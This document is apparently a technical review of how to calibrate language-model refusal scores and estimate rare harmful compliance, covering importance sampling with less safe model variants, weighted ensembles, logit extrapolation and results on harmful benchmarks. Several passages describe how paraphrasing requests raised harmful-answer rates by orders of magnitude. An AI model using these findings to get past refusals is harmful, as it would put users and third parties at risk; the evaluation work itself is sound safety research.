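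The table should also be broken down by type of prompt. Khan and Misri tested Laya, a model that gives a probability to each option in a list supplied by the user. Its overall ECE was 0.073, but the average over types of question was 0.143. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five, and these errors partly cancelled in the overall figure. The errors in a refusal score might also partly cancel if the score is too high on harmless prompts and too low on borderline ones.

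A reliability table can show perfect calibration even when the scores for individual prompts are wrong. The middle group's refusal rate of 0.70 could come from 20 prompts that the model always refuses and 20 that it refuses 40% of the time. Changing their scores from 0.50 to 0.70 would calibrate the group but leave every prompt's score off by 30 percentage points.

### Fitting and checking a correction

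*proxymate* (2026), a paper on using proxy measurements in statistics, defines the ideal correction as $m(s)$, the probability of the event among cases with score $s$. Replacing each score with $m(s)$ gives a calibrated score. Because $m$ is unknown, it must be estimated from prompts with sampled responses.

The logistic method, also called Platt scaling, assumes that $m$ has a simple S-shape. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a version that works on log-odds:

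$$\hat R = \sigma\bigl(a \operatorname{logit}(S) + b\bigr)$$

The logit is the log-odds of the score, and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back to a probability. If the scores are already calibrated, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which leaves them unchanged. An $a$ below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and $b$ shifts all scores up or down.

Fitting this to the three groups in the example gives $a \approx 0.57$ and $b \approx 0.30$, which changes the scores from 0.97, 0.50 and 0.02 to 0.91, 0.57 and 0.13. The ECE falls from 0.106 to 0.050. The middle score is still 13 points too low, because no curve of this shape passes through all three rates.

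Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower refusal probability. It would match the three rates exactly and bring the ECE to zero, but only because it was fitted to the same data. The scikit-learn documentation advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 samples because it tends to fit noise, so the logistic method is safer for these 200 prompts. Sampling ten responses per prompt wouldn't produce 2,000 independent samples, because all ten share one score.

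A fair test of either method uses prompts that were not used to fit it. When there are few prompts, cross-fitting makes better use of them. The developer splits the prompts into ten parts, corrects the scores in each part with a curve fitted to the other nine, and calculates the ECE of all the corrected scores together. A prompt, its rewordings and all the responses to them have to stay in the same part.

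Even this can be too optimistic if later prompts come from a different source. Khan and Misri corrected 33 versions of Laya with a separate temperature for each type of question. The correction reduced the error in 31 versions when they split the data at random, but in only 21 when they held out a whole dataset. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE of the released version from 0.073 to 0.173, because the types of question needed opposite corrections. Their data were synthetic, with labels written by a language model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

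The correction also needs refitting after every change to the model, template or decoding settings. This step is easy to forget when the correction is stored with the model. The released version of Laya comes with a table that gives a temperature for each type of question, but none of the 30 retrained versions that Khan and Misri examined had such a table.

A developer who only has to sort prompts may not need a calibrated probability. Besides their main method, Howard and colleagues describe a variant that predicts from a model's internal activations whether it will refuse under greedy decoding. For each model, they used separate prompts to choose two thresholds, one for confident refusals and one for confident non-refusals. For prompts between the thresholds, they used a slower check based on a short greedy opening. If no threshold was accurate enough, they skipped that shortcut. In the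 Laya experiment, too, setting a separate threshold for each type of question worked almost as well as recalibrating. With a target error rate of 10%, the model could answer 45.4% of the questions with separate thresholds, 46.3% after recalibration, and 6.9% with a single threshold and no correction.

### ProbGuard

A developer can also train a separate model to predict the outcome from the first few sets of token probabilities, instead of correcting a score afterwards. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for unsafe responses. It predicts the same kind of quantity as the refusal probability after $k$ tokens, but the judge checks for unsafe content instead of refusals.

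To get the target for each opening, they sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1 and took the share that a judge labelled unsafe. ProbGuard receives the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step of the opening, with their probabilities. It represents each step as a weighted average of those tokens' embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens. It first converts every token to its own vocabulary, so the same ProbGuard works with different models.

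Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on 3,000 harmful prompts and tested it on three other sets of 1,000 prompts, with responses from three models. The table shows results on one of these sets, PKU, after ten tokens. The second row is for a version of ProbGuard trained on the same target but given only the tokens the model actually wrote.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: Brier | ECE | Llama 3 8B: Brier | ECE | Gemma 2 9B: Brier | ECE |
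|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| ProbGuard, written tokens only | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.041 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream | 0.115 | 0.098 | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.367 | 0.422 |

Huang and colleagues report that ProbGuard's average Brier score across all nine combinations of model and prompt set was 79.6% lower than that of the best of 13 baselines, and its ECE was 71.9% lower. They also state that ProbGuard was the best calibrated in every combination, but their results include one exception, on Llama 3 with the SEval prompts, where a baseline called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE (0.094 against 0.099).

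The comparison favours ProbGuard because only ProbGuard learned to predict these shares. Llama Guard 3, for example, normally labels finished responses but here had to judge the first ten tokens. Fitting a logistic correction to each baseline would have made the test fairer. The version of ProbGuard without token probabilities is a better comparison and does nearly as well. Its Brier scores are somewhat higher, but its ECE is lower on two of the three models. Most of ProbGuard's advantage on these prompts therefore seems to come from training on sampled outcomes, and only a small part from the token probabilities.

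The target is also coarse because 16 continuations allow only 17 values, in steps of 6.25 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B on the PKU prompts, it was typically off by 7 points compared with estimates from 128 continuations. Squared, that error is about 0.005, or roughly a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.014, which is calculated here against the sampled share instead of a single outcome. The remaining 0.009 corresponds to a typical error of nearly 10 points. The judge also labelled 5.8% of safe responses as unsafe, so an opening that never leads to harm could have a target of about 6%.

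The same approach could predict refusals if a refusal judge labelled the continuations, but the training prompts would have to include borderline and harmless requests. Some hosted interfaces return only 20 tokens per position, fewer than the 50 that ProbGuard uses, although the results for written tokens suggest that this might reduce accuracy only slightly.

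## Estimating rare compliance

One minus a refusal score is a poor estimate of rare compliance. Suppose a model's response to a harmful request begins with "I" with probability 0.9999. Of the responses that begin with "I", 1 in 1,000 complies, and all other responses comply. The first-token refusal score is 0.9999, so the estimated compliance probability is 0.0001. The true probability is 0.9999 × 0.001 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 0.0011, which is eleven times as high.

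Most of the compliance here follows the usual refusal opening, so it is part of the overcount in the error formula for first-token scores. These scores can also overestimate compliance. If every response beginning with "I" were a refusal and only a tenth of the others complied, the true compliance probability would be 0.00001, a tenth of what the score implies.

Plain sampling has no such bias, but it needs a very large number of responses. For a compliance probability $C$ and $n$ responses, the standard error relative to $C$ is

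$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{C} = \sqrt{\frac{1-C}{nC}}$$

Estimating a compliance probability of 0.0001 with a relative error of 30% takes about 110,000 draws, of which about 11 comply. For a probability of one in a million, it takes 11 million.

### Sampling by opening

The probabilities of the openings can reduce this number. For each opening $o$, one appends it to the prompt, samples $n_o$ continuations and counts the $k_o$ that comply. The estimate weights each share by the opening's probability, which comes from its log-probability:

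$$\hat C(x) = \sum_o p(o \mid x)\,\frac{k_o}{n_o}$$

Suppose an opening has probability 0.0001 and leads to compliance 80% of the time. It contributes 0.00008 to the compliance probability. With 100 continuations, the standard error of the 80% is 4 percentage points, so the contribution has a standard error of 0.000004, or 5% of its value. Plain sampling would need about five million responses to be as precise.

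Now suppose that we sample 900 continuations of the main opening, which has probability 0.9999, and none of them complies. The 95% upper limit for its compliance probability is still about 0.3%, so the total could be anywhere between about 0.00008 and 0.0034. The 1,000 samples prove that the model sometimes complies and let us estimate how often it does so after the rare opening, but the main opening could still contribute about forty times as much compliance as the rare one. Lowering the limit for the main opening to 0.0001 would take about 30,000 continuations without any compliance.

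The saving therefore depends on where the compliance comes from. If $c_o$ is the share of continuations of opening $o$ that comply, the estimate's variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat C) = \sum_o p(o \mid x)^2\,\frac{c_o(1-c_o)}{n_o}$$

For a fixed total number of samples, the variance is smallest when $n_o$ is proportional to $p(o \mid x)\sqrt{c_o(1-c_o)}$. When one in 1,000 continuations of "I" complies and all other openings always lead to compliance, nearly all the samples should go to "I", but the variance is only 9% lower than with plain sampling. Splitting "I" into longer openings helps if some of them lead to compliance much more often than others. It helps little with delayed compliance, where complying and refusing responses may not differ until after a full sentence of refusal.

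Openings with no sampled continuations can add at most their total probability to the compliance probability. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) proves a bound of this type for a list of sequences, showing that the error is at most one minus the list's coverage. Estimating rare compliance therefore requires extremely high coverage. If a list covers 99.9% of the probability, the error can still be as large as 0.001, which is ten times a compliance probability of 0.0001. The 20 tokens that a hosted interface returns may cover even less.

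Someone with access to all the logits can treat the unlisted openings as one group and estimate how much they add to the probability of compliance. Setting the listed tokens' probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest, as Boyd and colleagues do for tokens that a query excludes, makes every sampled response start with an unlisted token. The group's estimated contribution is the share of these responses that comply, multiplied by the group's original total probability.

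### Importance sampling

Sampling by opening changes only how often each opening comes up. Importance sampling can change the probability of every token, by drawing full responses from a second distribution $q$ in which compliance is common. For rare compliance, $q$ is a less safe variant of the model. Let $h(x,y) = 1$ if the judge labels response $y$ as compliance and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

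$$C(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,h(x,y) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\,h(x,y)$$

The sum on the right is an average over responses drawn from $q$, so $n$ such responses can estimate it:

$$\hat C(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,h(x,y_i), \qquad w_i = e^{\log p(y_i \mid x) \,-\, \log q(y_i \mid x)}$$

Each log-probability in the weight $w_i$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. If a compliant response has a log-probability of −60 under the original model and −51 under the variant, its weight is $e^{-9}$, or about 0.00012.

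The estimate is right on average if $q$ can produce every compliant response that the original model can. This is the support condition. If some compliant responses have zero probability under $q$, the estimate leaves them out however many samples one draws. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat C) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_y \frac{p(y \mid x)^2\,h(x,y)}{q(y \mid x)} - C(x)^2\right)$$

The variance is large if $q$ rarely produces a compliant response that accounts for much of the original model's probability of complying. The ideal $q$ gives each compliant response a probability proportional to its probability under the original model, and gives all other responses zero. Every weight then equals $C(x)$ and the variance is zero, but building this distribution would require already knowing $C(x)$.

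An invented example with two groups of compliant responses shows what a poor match does. Within each group, all responses have the same weight.

| | Original model | Well-matched variant | Poorly matched variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.00008 | 0.40 | 0.499 |
| Group B | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| All compliance | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both variants comply half the time. With the well-matched one, every compliant response has a weight of 0.0002, and 11 draws are enough for a relative error of 30%. The poorly matched one needs about 450 draws, which is still far fewer than 110,000, but small samples from it are misleading. About 90% of the time, 100 draws contain no response from group B, and the estimate is about 0.00008 with an apparent standard error of 0.000008. If one appears, its weight of 0.02 raises the estimate to about 0.00028, almost three times the true value.

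Researchers often check for such problems with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, computed here over the compliant draws. This check would miss the problem in a run with no responses from group B, because the effective sample size would be about 50, which looks normal. With one such response, it would be about 2, which is a clear warning.

A run with no compliant responses is also hard to interpret. Zero events in $n$ draws are consistent with a probability of up to about $3/n$, but here that bound applies to the less safe variant, not the original model.

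Long responses make the weights less stable, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. Small systematic errors in the log-probabilities also add up, so an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, changes the weight of a 300-token response by a factor of 20. The log-probabilities of both models must therefore describe the distributions that the software samples from, including temperature and any truncation.

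### Tests on 313 harmful queries

The main test of this approach comes from Angell and colleagues, whose comparison of greedy decoding with 10,000 sampled answers covered five safety-tuned models. The 313 queries came from the StrongREJECT benchmark. A fine-tuned judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of queries that got at least one harmful answer:

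| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For importance sampling, they compared many candidates for $q$ on 10% of the queries, then used the one closest to the ideal distribution, as estimated from weighted harmful samples, for every query. To keep the weights stable, the candidates could blend the less safe variant's token probabilities with the original model's, which also guarantees the support condition. With equal parts of each, no token's ratio can exceed 2, although 20 tokens with a ratio of 2 would still produce a weight of about a million. The candidates could also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes the ratio exactly 1 for the rest of the response.

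*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a mixture of several distributions, a technique physicists call umbrella sampling. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments concern the readability of a small story-writing model's output, not safety.

Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 plain samples, and that 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for rarer behavior. In a separate test on harmless queries, it was larger for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) than for made-up facts, which were more common.

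This comparison provides little evidence about probabilities well below 0.0001. A single harmful answer in 10,000 gives an estimate of 0.0001, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.000003 to 0.00056. The researchers also excluded queries for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. By the counts in the table, that would be 82% of the queries for Olmo-3-7B. This exclusion distorts the comparison for the remaining queries. If the true probability is 0.00001, about one query in ten gets a harmful answer within 10,000 draws. The plain-sampling estimate for that query is then at least 0.0001, so a correct importance-sampling estimate would look at least ten times too low.

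The method requires access to the model's parameters, and the experiments covered only single-turn queries and models without reasoning. For a reasoning model, the weight would have to include the probability of the whole reasoning trace, even if the judge reads only the final answer. Since traces can be much longer than answers, the weights would probably vary more.

An estimate for one wording of a request may also be inaccurate for others. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but the effect persisted in fresh samples. With 100 new answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful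 answer to 11% of the queries in their original wording and to 61% in their worst paraphrase.

### Moving samples to promising responses

A newer method needs no less safe variant. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, extend the idea behind sampling by opening to the whole response. The procedure is:

1. Start $N$ responses, each with a weight of $1/N$, and have the original model write the first few tokens of each.
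2. Group the partial responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event.
3. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill them by drawing from the group's responses in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
4. Continue writing, and repeat the grouping at set intervals.
5. Add up the weights of the finished responses that the judge labels as the event.

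Suppose 98 of 100 partial responses look like refusals and two look like answers. After step 3, there are 50 of each, with a weight of 0.0196 for each apparent refusal and 0.0004 for each apparent answer. If 40 of the 50 apparent answers end up complying and no other responses do, the estimated probability of compliance is 40 × 0.0004 = 0.016.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any grouping rule, though a poor rule increases its variance. They group responses by the model's internal activations early on and by the judge's score later, because a judge can tell little from a few words. The method can copy a promising opening only after the model has produced it, and with 1,024 responses, an opening with probability 0.0001 comes up in about one run in ten. Sampling by opening avoids this problem by supplying the opening directly and using its log-probability.

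They compared their method with Angell and colleagues' importance sampling on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run and averaging five runs. The last column, calculated for this report, is the standard error that plain sampling would have with the same number of samples.

| Type of harmful request | Reference from 10,000 plain samples | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble | Standard error of plain sampling |
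|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% | 0.22 points |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% | 0.27 points |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% | 0.07 points |

The weighted ensemble came closer to the reference in all three cases. But its errors on the two more common events, 0.36 and 0.60 points, are larger than plain sampling would typically make. These events are too common to test a method for rare ones. The importance sampling also seems to have worked badly. On the disinformation request, only 2.34% of its draws were harmful, slightly fewer than the original model produces, although the second distribution is meant to make such responses common.

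In a test on a rarer event, a 33-million-parameter story model produced toxic stories with a probability of about 0.0000124 on one prompt. The best versions of the weighted ensemble were about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while random grouping was about a fifth as efficient. Liu and colleagues report errors as low as 1% against the reference value, but that value has a standard error of 28% because it comes from about a million samples, of which only 13 were toxic.

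The weighted ensemble has an advantage when the definition of compliance changes, for example because a developer decides to count partial answers. Its samples come from the original model, so a new judge can relabel them and the estimate is still right on average. Importance sampling draws from a second distribution, which may rarely produce the newly included responses if it was built for the old definition. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story until the event was about seven times as common, the error of the reused importance-sampling estimate grew to 58%. The error was at most 2.1% for the versions of the weighted ensemble that used internal activations.

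### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Pernice and Aranguri (2026) avoid weights altogether in a forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled response). Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, creates a series of models between the original and a less safe variant by averaging their logits at every token:

$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{variant}}$$

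At $\alpha = 1$ this is the original model, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is the variant. The method measures the compliance rate at values of $\alpha$ where compliance is reasonably common, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rates below 50%, and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$.

For example, if the rate is 30% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3% at $\alpha = 0.6$, it falls tenfold with each step of 0.1. Extrapolating four more steps to $\alpha = 1$ gives an estimate of 0.000003 for the original model. Extrapolation can greatly magnify sampling errors. If the 3% came from three compliant responses in 100 and there had been two instead, the estimate would be about 0.0000004, almost eight times lower. Using more values of $\alpha$ makes the fitted line less sensitive to these errors.

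Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful prompts from HarmBench. Among the prompts on which the model never complied in 100 rollouts, they tried to distinguish those with at least one compliant response in 100,000 rollouts from those with none. The method reached the same AUROC as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer rollouts. AUROC measures how well the method ranks prompts, so the estimated probabilities could all be ten times too high without affecting the result. The labels are also sensitive to judging errors. If the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, mistook one refusal in 100,000 for compliance, 63% of the prompts that the model always refuses would be mislabeled.

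Extrapolation also beat importance sampling, but this doesn't show that it would beat a tuned version. Pernice and Aranguri drew their importance samples directly from the less safe variant and reported no tuning, whereas Angell and colleagues searched for a second distribution with low variance.

The straight line is an empirical pattern, as the post acknowledges, and it may not hold for other models. Delayed compliance is one reason it could fail. Suppose that one in 1,000 responses complies after opening with a refusal, at every value of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ rises, the compliance rate would fall along a line and then level off near 0.001. A line fitted to the higher rates would miss the leveling off and could predict a rate of a few in a million.

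### The probability of a fixed text

The way to estimate rare compliance that uses the least compute requires no sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote one short harmful answer for each of 19 dangerous substances. They computed the answer's probability after each query by adding up its token log-probabilities in a single pass, because they needed estimates for up to 100,000 queries per substance.

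The probability of one fixed text leaves out every other way of giving the same information, including the same words in another order. If a model always gave the information in some form, but each token of a particular 12-token sentence had a probability of 0.6, that sentence would have a probability of only 0.2%. The fixed text's probability is therefore a lower bound on the probability of compliance, and can be far below it.

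Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a key word, given the query and the part of the answer before that word. This probability is usually much higher, but it leaves out the chance that the model would begin such an answer. On a request that the model nearly always refuses, the key word could have a probability of 90% while the compliance probability is one in a million.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" uses a small sample of queries to forecast the highest probability among many future ones. It converts each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$. For the ten highest scores, it fits a line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries above it, then extends the line to rarer queries. Forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 queries 72% of the time. The probability of a fixed text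 can work for such forecasts if it rises and falls with the probability of compliance, even if it is always far lower.

They checked this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or sometimes 500 responses to each query and searching for the key word anywhere in each one. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% in three quarters of cases. But searching for a key word is a crude test, because a refusal or a safety warning might also contain it.

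Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed text with importance-sampling estimates. They used estimates from 30% of their paraphrased queries to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. They split the queries at random, so paraphrases of the same request probably ended up in both parts, which would make prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

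Some research on rare outputs measures a different probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, always take the model's most probable next token, so a given input either produces the target token or doesn't. They estimate how often a randomly drawn input produces it. The two kinds of rarity combine in the overall compliance rate of a deployed model:

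$$\bar C = \sum_x D(x)\, C(x)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the probability of receiving prompt $x$. An overall compliance rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt has a compliance probability of one in a million, or that the model always complies with one prompt in a million and never with the rest. In the second case, sampling more responses to a typical prompt would reveal no compliance, so finding it would require searching over prompts.

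Wu and Hilton tested four methods on models with one, two or four layers, for target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and the true values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling over inputs worked better than methods that fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extrapolate to the rare event. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and the output was a single token, so the results may not carry over to full responses to real requests.

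For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that works and returns an estimate of zero, as Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite for such an estimate. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

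An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite scores for estimates of zero by adjusting each method's estimates using the true values, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

That choice changed which method did best. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, Parulekar and Liu's method, which reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones, beat the best activation-based method from the earlier work on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The penalties also matter for compliance estimates, because a developer who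 underestimates the risk may release an unsafe model, while overestimating it may only mean spending more on testing.
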